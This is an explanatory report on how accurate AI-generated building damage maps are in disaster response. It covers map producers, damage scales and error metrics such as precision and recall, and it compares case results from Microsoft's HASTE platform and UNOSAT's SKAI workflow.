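# Reliability Requirements for AI Damage Assessments in Disaster Response

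## What a damage map shows and how its errors are counted

A damage map gives an estimated damage state for each building, block or district in a disaster area, based on satellite or aerial images. Relief agencies use these maps after earthquakes, storms, floods, fires and bombardment because they must make their most urgent decisions before anyone has surveyed the ground. Within hours, they have to decide where to send rescue teams, how much shelter to bring in and which routes aid convoys should take. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on a mapping platform from Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, notes that these decisions depend on knowing which neighbourhoods fared worst. Soon afterwards, engineers must also decide which streets to inspect first.

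After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, used maps from the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) to find the hardest-hit areas and rank places for first responders. According to UNOSAT, OCHA also used the building damage data to estimate patterns of displacement. Any error in the maps would have carried over into the displacement estimates.

### Who makes the maps

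In Europe, the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service (Copernicus) handles damage mapping. It operates around the clock and maps disasters anywhere in the world. Only authorised users can trigger it directly. Each participating country has one, usually its civil protection authority. Everyone else must send requests through an authorised user, under the rules in the *Manual for CEMS-Rapid Mapping Products* (2020) from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

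UNOSAT offers a similar service for natural disasters and conflicts, with analysts on call all year. It gets its images from free sources, commercial vendors, donations and the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, an agreement under which space agencies supply images after a disaster. UNOSAT can activate the Charter on behalf of UN agencies and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, according to the humanitarian guidance page *Satellite Imagery*. The Charter covers only natural and technological disasters, not wars.

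Volunteers coordinated by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team also make maps, tracing features from images by hand. After Cyclone Chido crossed Mayotte in December 2024, volunteers sorted buildings into four classes of visible wind damage. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Building damage assessment* describes this method as unsuitable for earthquakes. Company laboratories are the newest producers. Robinson and colleagues, for example, report that their platform or its predecessors have supported the response to more than thirty disasters since 2023.

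Most users of damage maps are relief agencies and civil protection authorities, but field engineers rely on the maps too. When Britain's Earthquake Engineering Field Investigation Team went to Türkiye in 2023, its remote-sensing group used several damage maps to pick districts with a good mix of damage (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024, *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes*). The field team then surveyed 330 structures.

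### From image to map

After the first of those earthquakes, on 6 February 2023, the Copernicus Emergency Management Service was activated within four hours and had 20 areas to map. Its first map with building grades, for the town of Afşin, came after 40 hours (Copernicus Emergency Management Service, 2023). By 10 February it had delivered 53 maps. This was close to its normal speed. Its average delivery time is 24 to 48 hours, with a limit of five days (Copernicus Emergency Management Service, 2025).

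Much of the delay probably comes from waiting for images. According to the space company Telespazio (2025), a grading map takes about ten hours to produce, and a delineation map, which only outlines the affected area, takes about seven. But the images used for the Türkiye maps were taken between 7 and 9 February, so the analysts had nothing to grade on the day of the earthquake.

The damage a map can show depends on the kind of image used to make it. Optical satellites photograph the ground from almost directly overhead. The best commercial ones resolve about 0.3 metres, enough to make out a hole in a roof, while the free European Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres across, roughly the size of a house. Optical images show collapsed buildings and missing roofs well, but they show very little of a wall and nothing at night or under cloud. In Antakya, Voelker and colleagues found a building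 with very heavy damage to its sides that an automated map made from overhead images had rated as 0% damaged.

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo, so it works in the dark and through cloud. It also looks sideways, so in principle it can capture walls. But its images are grainy, geometrically distorted, hard to read and difficult to line up with buildings. Many radar products therefore measure how much the echo from each spot has changed since before the disaster, instead of relying on the image. Voelker and colleagues examined two such products, with pixels of 30 and 7 metres, which are too coarse to grade single buildings. They judged radar at that resolution best suited to finding larger areas of collapse.

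The next step is to match pixels to buildings. Mappers take footprints, the outlines of buildings on a map, from open collections such as OpenStreetMap, whose completeness varies by region. A building missing from the footprints gets no damage estimate. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) describes the image collection usually used for training in the field. For that collection, people drew the outlines on the image from before the disaster and then laid them over the image from after it, because a disaster can change an outline beyond recognition. The two images rarely line up exactly. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports correcting an offset of up to 5 metres in the Turkish town of İslahiye, enough in a dense street to put one building's rubble inside its neighbour's outline.

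Analysts usually judge damage by comparing an image from before the event with one from after, which helps them tell new damage from a roof that was already in poor repair. This method fails when the earlier image is missing or years old. For that reason, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, argue that working systems should rely mainly on the image from after the event and treat the earlier one as a bonus. They also note that human experts still make most Copernicus maps by eye, despite all the research on automation.

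Software breaks the judgement into smaller steps. In one of the two methods that Robinson and colleagues describe, an analyst draws shapes on the new image around some damaged buildings, some intact ones and some background. A small model trains on those labels alone, then classifies every pixel in the scene. For each footprint the program computes

damage fraction = pixels in the footprint that the model marks as damaged ÷ valid pixels in the footprint

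and repeats the count with margins of 10 and 20 metres, to allow for poor alignment and for rubble that has spilled outwards. One round of labelling, training and review takes an hour or two. What comes out is a number between 0 and 1 for each building, and somebody still has to choose the cut-off above which a building counts as damaged. A low cut-off catches more of the damage and raises more false alarms.

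The last step is publication. Copernicus delivers ready-to-print maps and a package of data files. Cioppa and colleagues report that, in practice, the damage layer typically has points only for buildings in the damaged categories. A building without a point may have looked intact, or the analyst may have run out of time before reaching it.

### Three damage scales

Engineers on the ground in Europe grade earthquake damage with the scale that Grünthal (1998), in *European Macroseismic Scale 1998*, set out, known as EMS-98. It has five grades, with separate descriptions for masonry and for reinforced concrete. For masonry they run as follows:

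- Grade 1, negligible to slight: hairline cracks in very few walls.
- Grade 2, moderate: cracks in many walls, falling plaster, partial collapse of chimneys.
- Grade 3, substantial to heavy: large cracks in most walls, roof tiles detached.
- Grade 4, very heavy: serious failure of walls, partial failure of roofs and floors.
- Grade 5, destruction: total or near-total collapse.

Grünthal advises inspectors to examine a building inside and out, since the outside may be misleading. Most of the damage that distinguishes grade 1 from grade 3 is on walls, where satellite images cannot show it.

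Copernicus nevertheless began with five classes modelled on EMS-98. Cotrufo, Sandu and colleagues (2018) tested these classes in *Building damage assessment scale tailored to remote sensing vertical imagery*. They compared the Copernicus satellite maps of the August 2016 earthquake in central Italy with their own unhurried reading of sharper aerial photographs. In the villages of Saletta, Casale and Illica, the satellite maps showed the right grade for between 6% and 50% of the buildings in the middle grades. Only 9% to 25% of the buildings mapped in those grades belonged there. When the researchers merged the middle grades into one, overall accuracy in the three villages rose from 51–60% to 62–69%.

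So Copernicus cut the scale to four categories, which it has used since October 2017. *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), a guideline from the international working group of satellite mappers (IWG-SEM), defines them for any overhead image. "Destroyed" means that more than half of the building has collapsed, or that some part has collapsed to the ground floor. "Damaged" covers anything from lost roof tiles or a fallen chimney to a partly collapsed roof. "Possibly damaged" means that the damage is uncertain because of shadow, a poor image or traces of debris nearby. The fourth category is "no visible damage", though IWG-SEM warns that such a building may still have structural damage.

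Cotrufo and colleagues then tried the new categories on the village of Pescara del Tronto and reached 81% accuracy, compared with 60% for the original Copernicus map. Some of that gain must come from the extra time the researchers had, since they had no deadline and the Copernicus analysts had only hours.

The xBD scale also has four levels, but it is designed to cover every kind of disaster. "Minor damage" covers a partly burnt building, missing roof elements, visible cracks, or water around the structure. "Major damage" covers partial collapse of a wall or roof, or a building surrounded by water or mud. "Destroyed" covers complete collapse, scorching, and burial under water or mud, and everything else is "no damage". Gupta and colleagues call the scale a first attempt and concede that it is less precise than a scale for in-person inspection.

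The following table applies the three sets of definitions to the same buildings.

| State of the building | EMS-98 (field survey) | xBD (images) | Copernicus since 2017 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry, cracks in many walls, roof whole | Grade 2 | No damage, unless the cracks show from above | No visible damage |
| Masonry, large cracks in most walls, roof tiles gone | Grade 3 | Minor damage | Damaged |
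| Masonry, walls failing, part of the roof fallen in | Grade 4 | Major damage | Damaged |
| Total collapse | Grade 5 | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Whole roof, small traces of rubble alongside | Depends on inspection | No damage | Possibly damaged |
| Sound house standing in floodwater | None: the scale covers earthquakes | Minor or major damage | Possibly damaged, if the current left traces |

Total collapse is the only grade that converts between damage scales without ambiguity. A field engineer would grade a house that has lost its roof tiles as "substantial to heavy" damage, while xBD labels it "minor". The Copernicus category "damaged" covers parts of three EMS-98 grades, and separating them requires going back to the images. "Possibly damaged" is the hardest category to convert because it records the analyst's confidence, while the other grades record severity. Cioppa and colleagues compared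 the common scales and matched "possibly damaged" to "minor damage" in xBD and to "intact" in BRIGHT, a newer dataset that includes radar images. The same building can therefore be counted as damaged or undamaged, depending on the conversion.

Guo and colleagues point out that xBD defines flood damage largely by what surrounds the building, so a model that detects water can assign the correct label without detecting any damage to the building itself.

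### Counting the errors

To measure a map's error, evaluators usually group the damage grades into two classes, damaged and undamaged, and compare each building's class with a reference, ideally a field survey. The measured error depends on which grades count as damaged. Robinson and colleagues include everything from minor damage upwards, while Voelker and colleagues, who cared most about collapse, include only the top grade.

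Each building then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a damaged building that the map marks as damaged. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is an undamaged building that the map marks as damaged. A false negative (FN), or missed damage, is a damaged building that the map shows as undamaged. A true negative (TN) is an undamaged building that the map shows as undamaged.

Suppose a disaster has damaged 50 of a town's 1,000 buildings. One map marks no buildings as damaged. A second map correctly marks 40 of the 50 damaged buildings but also wrongly marks 95 undamaged ones.

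| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Blank map | Second map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all buildings with the right label | (TP + TN) / all | 95% | 89.5% |
| Recall | share of damaged buildings that the map marks | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | share of marked buildings that are damaged | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 30% |
| Specificity | share of undamaged buildings left unmarked | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
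| Base rate | share of all buildings that are damaged | (TP + FN) / all | 5% | 5% |

The blank map wins on accuracy and is worthless. This is more than a classroom trick. On xBD, a program that answered "no damage" every time would score about 75%. Researchers often report the F1 score in place of accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the blank map would score zero on it. But F1 merges two kinds of error that cost a relief agency quite different things, and Cioppa and colleagues object that it adds no information to the two figures it comes from. (Remote-sensing papers often write "producer's accuracy" for recall and "user's accuracy" for precision.)

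The second map's precision looks poor, with seven of every ten marked buildings undamaged. Part of the cause is the town and not the map. Precision follows from the other measures:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In a town where half of the 1,000 buildings are damaged, the same mapping method, still with 80% recall and 90% specificity, marks 400 damaged buildings and 50 sound ones as damaged. Its precision rises from 30% to 89%. A precision figure from a heavily damaged city therefore doesn't show how precise the method will be in a lightly damaged one, even if its recall and specificity are the same in both.

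The Copernicus satellite map of Accumoli, another of the Italian towns that Cotrufo and colleagues checked, was nearly blank. Aerial photographs showed damage to 39 of 153 buildings, but the map marked only one. Its accuracy was 75%, its precision and specificity were both 100%, and its recall was under 3%. Two of the 38 buildings it missed had been destroyed. Cotrufo and colleagues attribute such misses partly to the satellite image's half-metre resolution and partly to the deadline of a few hours.

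The 2023 Türkiye maps show a milder version on a much larger scale. Voelker and colleagues compared the Copernicus map with the Turkish environment ministry's ground survey, counting only collapse as damage. The two agreed on 96.1% of buildings, yet the Copernicus map missed 50.3% of the buildings the ministry listed as collapsed. Some of these misses may arise because the ministry's data were still changing and "collapsed" on the ground need not mean the same as "destroyed" from above, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of them.

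The reference data used to check a damage map can also miss damage. Cotrufo and colleagues checked satellite images against aerial photographs, and the validation tool in Microsoft's platform uses an analyst's reading of the imagery. If a building's damage doesn't show in any overhead image, the building is marked as undamaged in both the map and the reference, and the measured recall is too high.

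A single score also doesn't show where in a town the errors fall. Damage clusters, so software can score well by judging the surrounding area instead of the individual building. Guo and colleagues tested nine models on xBD and found that every one missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly intact. Missing them barely lowers the overall score, because outside the flood events such buildings make up only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD, but they made up 43% in İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

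Mappers, relief workers and engineers who know these figures still disagree about what to do with them. Some would publish a map within hours and state its error, because search teams can't wait for a better one. Others would publish nothing until trained people have checked the map, because an agency can't easily recall teams it has sent out based on a wrong map. Still others would use any map only to decide where to send inspectors, who would then determine each building's condition on the ground.

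## The case for publishing within hours and stating the error

People who want damage maps published at once argue that a civil protection office will send out search teams on the first day, with or without a map. A better map in week two comes too late to guide that decision, so the office's only choice is between a rough map and none. Qehaja makes this argument for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in *Better crisis data, faster recovery*. UNDP's RAPIDA assessments combine satellite images, AI and information from the ground, and aim to give a first picture within 72 hours, which field teams then correct. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, UNDP's debris estimate nearly doubled, to 2.1 million tonnes. Qehaja treats such revisions as a normal part of an assessment, but planners who relied on the early figure were working with about half the final one.

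An early map also covers places nobody has reported from. Juan Lavista Ferres, who heads Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, told GeekWire that responders need to know where to send people and "which part are they not considering".

The second half of the argument concerns the error. A user who knows a map's precision and recall can correct for them, at least in the total:

damaged buildings ≈ marked buildings × precision ÷ recall

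In the earlier example of a town with 50 damaged buildings, the second map marked 135 buildings, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 80%. The formula gives 135 × 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 50, which is the right total even though most of the marked buildings were undamaged. An agency could use that total to order tents, but it still wouldn't know which 50 families needed them.

Microsoft's lab is the main proponent of this view, and its platform, HASTE, produces an error report alongside each map. An analyst draws a sample of buildings and judges them by eye. HASTE then calculates the map's precision and recall and estimates the total number of damaged buildings, with a 95% confidence interval. Robinson and colleagues describe the maps as aids for setting priorities and say they don't replace field validation, which the lab places after publication.

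Other organisations report similar savings in time. The World Food Programme says that SKAI, a tool it developed with Google Research, delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77% lower cost, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). Neither figure measures how much sooner help reached people.

### Why the lab trains a new model for each disaster

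The lab began by working with 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, on a more general tool. *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery* (Gholami, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a deep-learning model that gives up some accuracy to run much faster. Models of this kind learn from past disasters and compare an image from before the new disaster with one from after. They do well when both images are clean and the new disaster resembles the old ones. Robinson and colleagues say that neither condition usually holds in the first day of a real response. The earlier image may be years old or missing, and the satellite, its viewing angle and the style of building all change from one disaster to the next.

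Lavista Ferres said of general models, "The Earth is too different, the natural disasters are too different" (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft's AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role in the aftermath*). A per-event model avoids this problem by learning only from the image it has to classify.

The drawback of this solution is that a new model has no track record. The accuracy of the model used in the last disaster is a weak guide to the accuracy of this one, since a different analyst may have trained it on different labels. Somebody has to measure the error again each time, within the same few hours.

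### How HASTE makes a map

In the first of HASTE's two methods, described in the previous section, an analyst outlines examples on the new image and a small model learns from them. The model is a U-Net, a common type of network that assigns a class to every pixel. It starts with general visual features learned from a large collection of photographs, so a small number of labels can be enough. During training, HASTE ignores unlabelled pixels and surrounds each labelled building with a strip a few metres wide, labelled as background, to teach the model where buildings end.

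Precise labels take time, but an analyst can often see at a glance that a whole district is undamaged. HASTE lets the analyst outline such an area roughly and adds a penalty for any damage the model predicts inside it. Training then minimises

loss = average cross-entropy over labelled pixels + average p(damaged) over cleared pixels

Cross-entropy is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The second term is the average probability of damage that the model assigns in the cleared area. Lowering it reduces false alarms, but if the analyst has overlooked a collapsed house there, the penalty also trains the model to miss similar ones.

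The trained model then classifies the whole scene, and HASTE calculates the damaged fraction of each building's footprint. A value of 0.9 means that the model classed 90% of the footprint as damaged, not that the building has lost 90% of its structure or has a 90% chance of being damaged. Yet O'Brien reported the lab's results for Mandalay as buildings with "80% to 100% damage", and the lab itself has described the figure both as the extent of damage and as a likelihood.

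The second method skips the training of a pixel model. A vision model that has already learned from other images converts the scene into a grid of numerical features. HASTE averages the features inside each footprint, so that every building becomes a list of numbers of the same length, *x*. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them. Once there are at least three, covering at least two classes, the analyst's web browser fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. With *y* = 1 for a damaged building and −1 for an intact one, it looks for the weights *w* and the constant *c* that minimise

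average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + c))) + (0.01 ÷ 2) × ‖w‖²

The first term penalises wrong answers and low-confidence ones. The second keeps the weights small so that the classifier doesn't just memorise a handful of buildings. With about a thousand features per building, an ordinary laptop scores roughly 100,000 buildings a second, so the analyst sees the effect of each new label immediately. The first method needs an hour or two for each round, but it can show damage between building footprints, which the second method misses.

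Robinson and colleagues tested the second method on xBD, the standard image collection, using only the images taken after each disaster. They scored the classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random damaged building above a random intact one. Guessing scores 0.5. With labels for 1% of the training buildings, a few dozen per disaster, the best vision models reached 0.84. A conventional network reached 0.77 with the same labels and 0.88 with all of them. The best vision models matched 0.88 with 5% of the labels.

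HASTE's default is MOSAIKS, a fast set of random image filters that needs little compute, rather than one of those models. It scored 0.70 with 1% of the labels and 0.84 with half of them. The score also doesn't account for the choice of a cut-off, so an agency can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. And xBD images line up with their footprints better than most images in a real response do. Robinson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Wherever they name the method used in a real response, it is the first one, so there is no error rate from the field yet for the faster method.

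### Results from five disasters

The best-documented test followed a tornado that killed 16 people in Mississippi on 24 March 2023 and did its worst damage in the town of Rolling Fork. A satellite took a clear image the next day, and on 26 March the lab gave the American Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo et al., 2023) reports that the model learned from 153 labelled examples, 48 of them damaged buildings, and that the work took less than two hours.

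They checked the map twice. First they chose 250 buildings at random and judged them from the satellite image, separately from the labelling used for training. The map had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.74 against those judgements. Later they obtained the records of Red Cross workers who had graded damage at 909 addresses in the town, and matched 830 of those addresses to a building within 20 metres. Against these records, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.80 when both "major damage" and "destroyed" counted as damaged, and precision was 0.84 and recall 0.90 when only "destroyed" counted.

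If the last two pairs of figures use the same cut-off, as the paper implies, the map found about 15% of the buildings that had major damage but still stood. Of every 1,000 points it marked, about 862 had at least major damage and 840 were destroyed, which leaves 22 with major damage only. The recall figures imply that for every 1,000 marked points there were about 1,076 with at least major damage and 933 destroyed, so about 143 had major damage only. Recall was 80% for Rolling Fork as a whole because most of the badly damaged buildings there were destroyed. The same method would have missed far more in a town where more of the badly damaged houses were still standing.

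The lab's best scores came from the August 2023 fire in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui. The satellite images became available at 9 am Pacific time, and the lab delivered its map by 1 pm. Robinson and colleagues report an accuracy of about 97%, with 99% recall and 96% precision. The map covered 2,810 buildings, of which 1,722 had a damaged fraction above 20%, according to Maui Now's *Lahaina Wildfire Damage Evaluated Using Microsoft's AI Solutions*. At Rolling Fork the lab had counted a building as damaged if the fraction was above zero, so the two sets of scores use different cut-offs.

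A second count of the damage in Lahaina was higher than Microsoft's. The Pacific Disaster Center and Maui's emergency agency estimated that the fire had damaged or destroyed 2,207 of 2,719 exposed structures, the University of Hawaiʻi reported. The two counts may not cover exactly the same area, and the centre included light damage. But if they covered the same buildings and the centre was right, the Microsoft map found at most 78% of the damage, well short of 99%. The centre's count can't settle the matter, because it was also made from overhead imagery. Its fact sheet credits an image taken on 10 August (Pacific Disaster Center).

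Cloud blocked a satellite's view of Mandalay just after sunrise on 29 March 2025, the morning after the Myanmar earthquake. Another satellite captured the city a few hours later, O'Brien reports. Microsoft's lab then trained a model and found 515 buildings with a damaged fraction of at least 80%, and another 1,524 between 20% and 80%. Microsoft released the result as a "preliminary guide" that would need verification on the ground. UNOSAT's *Damage Assessment in Mandalay & Sagaing Districts, Myanmar* (2025), with data up to 3 April, counted 1,076 destroyed or damaged structures within the city boundary and 519 potentially damaged ones, for a total of at most 1,595, compared with Microsoft's 2,039. Nobody had checked UNOSAT's count in the field either, and the two maps may have covered different areas.

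Hurricane Melissa, which reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025, shows the lab's current practice. It mapped four areas with the first method, adding a class for cloud. Robinson and colleagues report these results, in which the totals cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres in the two satellite areas:

| Area | Images | Footprints under cloud | Recall | Precision | Estimated damaged buildings | 95% interval |
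|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | Satellite | 65,000 of 110,000 | 96% | 82% | 31,000 | 26,000–37,000 |
| Montego Bay | Satellite | 17,000 of 61,000 | 86% | 71% | 18,000 | 15,000–20,000 |
| St. Elizabeth | Aerial | Not given | 76% | 91% | 20,000 | Not given |
| Westmoreland | Aerial | Not given | Not given | Not given | 21,000 | Not given |

In Black River, cloud covered 59% of the buildings, and the 96% recall applies only to the rest. If damage was as common under the cloud as outside it, the map may have found well under half of the area's damaged buildings.

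According to Robinson and colleagues, the Black River total of 31,000 is 62% of the buildings large enough to assess, which makes about 50,000 buildings. But only 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud, so the estimate seems to include buildings that nobody could see, on the assumption that they fared like the visible ones. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that this assumption is wrong, which could happen because a hurricane's cloud and damage may both vary along the coast.

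The lab mapped Toamasina in Madagascar twice after Cyclone Gezani. The first map used an image from 15 February 2026 covering 90 square kilometres. It showed 23,000 damaged buildings, or 55% of all buildings above 50 square metres, with 97% recall and 79% precision. The second used an image from 29 March covering 40 square kilometres and showed 13,000 damaged buildings, or 43%, with 83% recall and 87% precision. Madagascar's president had said that the storm damaged or destroyed 75% of the city, according to ClickOrlando's *Cyclone Gezani leaves 36 dead and thousands of homes destroyed in Madagascar* (2026). The size limit could explain part of the gap between his figure and the lab's, because it excludes small houses, which are often the weakest.

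Many buildings that the February map marked as damaged had no mark in March. Robinson and colleagues suggest that repair, clean-up, a change in visibility or disagreement between the two models could explain this. The published error rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of model disagreement. Of every 100 buildings marked in February, about 79 were damaged and 21 were sound. If nobody had repaired anything, the March map, with a recall of 83%, would miss about 13 of the 79. Its precision, recall and damage rate imply a specificity of about 91%, so it would also leave about 19 of the 21 sound buildings unmarked. In total, about 32 of the 100 would lose their mark without any repairs. The true figure is probably lower, since both models may well misclassify the same buildings. Even so, treating the difference between the two maps as recovery would count many model errors as repairs.

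### Agreement with a person reading the same image

A stated error is useful only if it measures what the user takes it to measure. Apart from Rolling Fork, the precision and recall figures above measure agreement with an expert reading of the scene, as Robinson and colleagues say. Even if the analyst who checked Black River worked independently of the one who trained the model, both could have had the same view of every roof. At Rolling Fork, where both kinds of check exist, recall was 6 points higher against the field records than against the image, and precision was 10 points lower. The higher recall is unexpected, because a check against the image leaves out hidden damage and so should overstate recall. Part of the reason may be that an analyst looking at an image marks any visible damage, while the field comparison counted only major damage and destruction. The samples also differed,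 and the matching of addresses to buildings was imperfect. So a user can't convert an image-based score into a field score by subtracting a fixed amount.

The kind of disaster also matters. Fire and wind do much of their damage to roofs, where a satellite can see it, and the lab's high scores come from a fire, a tornado and two tropical storms. Earthquake damage is harder to detect. When outside researchers compared the lab's 2023 map of Türkiye with ground data on health facilities, recall was 43%. An image-based score from an earthquake therefore deserves much less trust than the same score from a fire. The lab could make this clear on its maps by labeling the score "agreement with an analyst's reading of the image" instead of "recall".

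### How many buildings a check needs

Even a perfect reference would leave the problem of numbers. Recall depends only on the damaged buildings in the sample, and in a lightly damaged town a random sample contains very few. Suppose that 5% of buildings are damaged and an analyst checks 400 at random. About 20 of them will be damaged. If the map has marked 16 of the 20, the measured recall is 80%, and the usual 95% margin is

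1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.18

The true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. A formula better suited to small samples gives 58% to 92%, which is about as wide. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the analyst would need about 250 damaged buildings, which would take nearly 5,000 checks. Those checks would use up time that the first-day map was meant to save.

Uncertainty about the map's recall makes any corrected total uncertain too. In the town with 50 damaged buildings, the map marked 40. Assuming a recall of 98% gives a corrected total of 41, and assuming 62% gives 65.

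Damage rates this low occur even in hard-hit places. In İslahiye, after the 2023 earthquakes, 176 (7%) of the 2,496 buildings that Guo and colleagues scored were damaged or destroyed. A random sample of 400 would have contained about 28 damaged or destroyed buildings. On the Venezuelan coast in 2026, the lab's map flagged 12% of the cloud-free buildings. Jamaica and Toamasina were easier to check because about half of the buildings were damaged. The interval for Black River is about as wide as one from a simple random sample of 75 buildings, but even a sample that small would include about 46 damaged buildings.

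Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort. The analyst divides the buildings into groups, checks a chosen number in each, and weights each result by the size of its group. How much this helps depends on the groups. In a town of 10,000 buildings, 500 of them damaged, a map with 80% recall and 90% specificity marks 1,350 buildings as damaged, of which 400 are, and leaves 8,650 unmarked, of which 100 are damaged. Suppose the analyst can use the map's scores to split the unmarked buildings into 1,000 borderline cases, with 80 of the missed ones, and 7,650 that look clearly intact, with the other 20. With 400 checks, the approximate margins are as follows.

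| Buildings checked | Margin on recall (true value 80%) | Margin on precision (true value 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | ±18 points | ±12 points |
| 200 marked, 200 unmarked | ±21 points | ±6 points |
| 100 marked, 150 borderline, 150 clearly intact | ±13 points | ±9 points |

Splitting the checks evenly between marked and unmarked buildings halves the margin on precision but slightly widens the one on recall. The 200 checks of unmarked buildings would find only two or three damaged buildings that the map missed, each representing 43 buildings in the town. The third design does better because it concentrates checks where the map probably missed damage, but its advantage depends on the quality of the map's scores. The models tested by Guo and colleagues often missed damaged houses among intact neighbours. If such houses end up in the "clearly intact" group, the gain shrinks.

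The weighting is essential. If an analyst pooled the 200 marked and 200 unmarked buildings without weighting them, they would find about 59 damaged buildings in the first group and 2 in the second. They would then report a recall of about 96%, even though the map had missed a fifth of the damage.

### Whether the error reaches the user

The lab released its Jamaican data on 31 October 2025, three days after landfall. The catalogue entry, Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025), names the image suppliers but gives no precision, recall or interval, and neither does the entry for Mandalay, Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Myanmar Earthquake* (2025). The lab's validation reports for Jamaica contain such figures, but someone who downloads a layer from the catalogue doesn't see them there. An agency that sees only a general warning, like the one on the Mandalay results, knows to be careful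 but can't tell whether one in ten alarms is false or one in two.

People also drop the caveats from figures as they pass them on. About a week after Melissa, the medical aid organisation Direct Relief used the lab's application to estimate that the storm had damaged 76% of structures in the Black River area. Direct Relief's *Using technology to measure power outages critical infrastructure damage after Hurricane Melissa* (2025) said this was hard to confirm because it included areas under cloud. But the article's opening summary applied the 76% to storm-hit areas of Jamaica in general and did not mention the cloud. The lab's later interval for Black River works out at 52% to 74%, so the early figure was just above it.

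Microsoft has made a similar mistake with its own numbers. Its *AI-driven solutions*, a page promoting the lab's work, lists 2,810 buildings in Lahaina as "extensively damaged", but that was the total the lab had examined, including 1,088 that its map showed as largely unharmed.

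## The case for publishing only after people have checked the map

Warnings and error figures tend to get lost as a map passes from one organisation to the next, so some mappers would rather remove the errors before publishing. They argue that a relief agency chooses a map by who published it, because the agency has neither the images nor the time to test it. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for UNOSAT, the UN Secretary-General's office and Google, write that the humanitarian sector respects UNOSAT's analyses as the best in the industry. This is partly UNOSAT's assessment of its own work, but agencies do use its maps widely. Its reputation rests on analysts who compare images from before and after a disaster by eye. If UNOSAT released raw model output under the same name, it could lose trust that took years to build because of a few obvious mistakes.

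Something like this happened in Louisiana after Hurricane Laura. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case, citing a study by the US National Academies. Agencies in the city of Lake Charles used drone images instead of visiting houses. The people reading the images misjudged the damage, which led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired, and the agencies rejected remote inspection for future disasters. The case supports the argument about trust, but it also raises doubt about the proposed remedy, because people had misread the images.

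Checking also takes time. UNOSAT's *M7.7 28 March 2025 Sagaing Earthquake, Satellite-Based Comprehensive Damage Assessment Report* (2025) came out on 13 June, eleven weeks after the earthquake in Myanmar. Analysts from UNOSAT, Copernicus and ICube-SERTIT, a mapping service at the University of Strasbourg, had examined images of 4,236 square kilometres by eye and counted 28,672 damaged or potentially damaged buildings. Relief agencies could see some results sooner, because UNOSAT opened a live web map on the day of the earthquake and added each analysis as it became ready. Some of the images were also taken only in late April. Still, examining images of such a large area by eye is slow, and UNOSAT used AI to speed it up.

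### How analysts use SKAI at UNOSAT

UNOSAT's system came out of DISHA, a coalition of aid agencies, foundations and companies led by UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab. Bromley and colleagues describe how the system combines three Google models with two rounds of human work.

First, analysts obtain sharp images from before and after the disaster, which can take from less than a day to several days, and convert them to a common colour format. A model called Open Buildings then traces the building footprints, unless OpenStreetMap already has them. SKAI Zero-Shot, a version of SKAI that needs no examples from the new disaster, then makes a first pass, scoring damage from the later image alone. It produces a heatmap that analysts use to decide where to look more closely.

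The analysts then draw a stratified sample of buildings, with a higher share of damaged ones than in the town as a whole, and label each building by comparing the two images. They use these labels to tune a second version of SKAI to the disaster, which classifies the remaining buildings. In the second round of human work, an analyst reviews the result and corrects it where necessary. UNOSAT publishes the map only after this review, on its own site and on two humanitarian data portals. Only UNOSAT's analysts have access to the tool, so nobody else sees the uncorrected version.

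UNOSAT's process is close to what Microsoft's lab does with HASTE, except in the last step. Before publication, UNOSAT's analysts correct the errors, while Microsoft's analysts only measure them.

The stratified sample matters because the model needs many examples. Bromley and colleagues found that the best models had at least 500 in each class. In a town where 5% of buildings are damaged, an analyst choosing at random would have to label about 10,000 buildings to find 500 damaged ones. An analyst using the heatmap would have to label far fewer. But some places don't have 500 damaged buildings; the part of İslahiye described earlier had only 176 that were damaged or destroyed. The heatmap can also steer the sample away from damage that the first pass fails to recognise. If analysts rarely label such buildings, the tuned model has little chance to learn to recognise them. Bromley and colleagues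 list both problems, too few examples and unrepresentative samples, as work still to do.

### Nine past disasters and the first live ones

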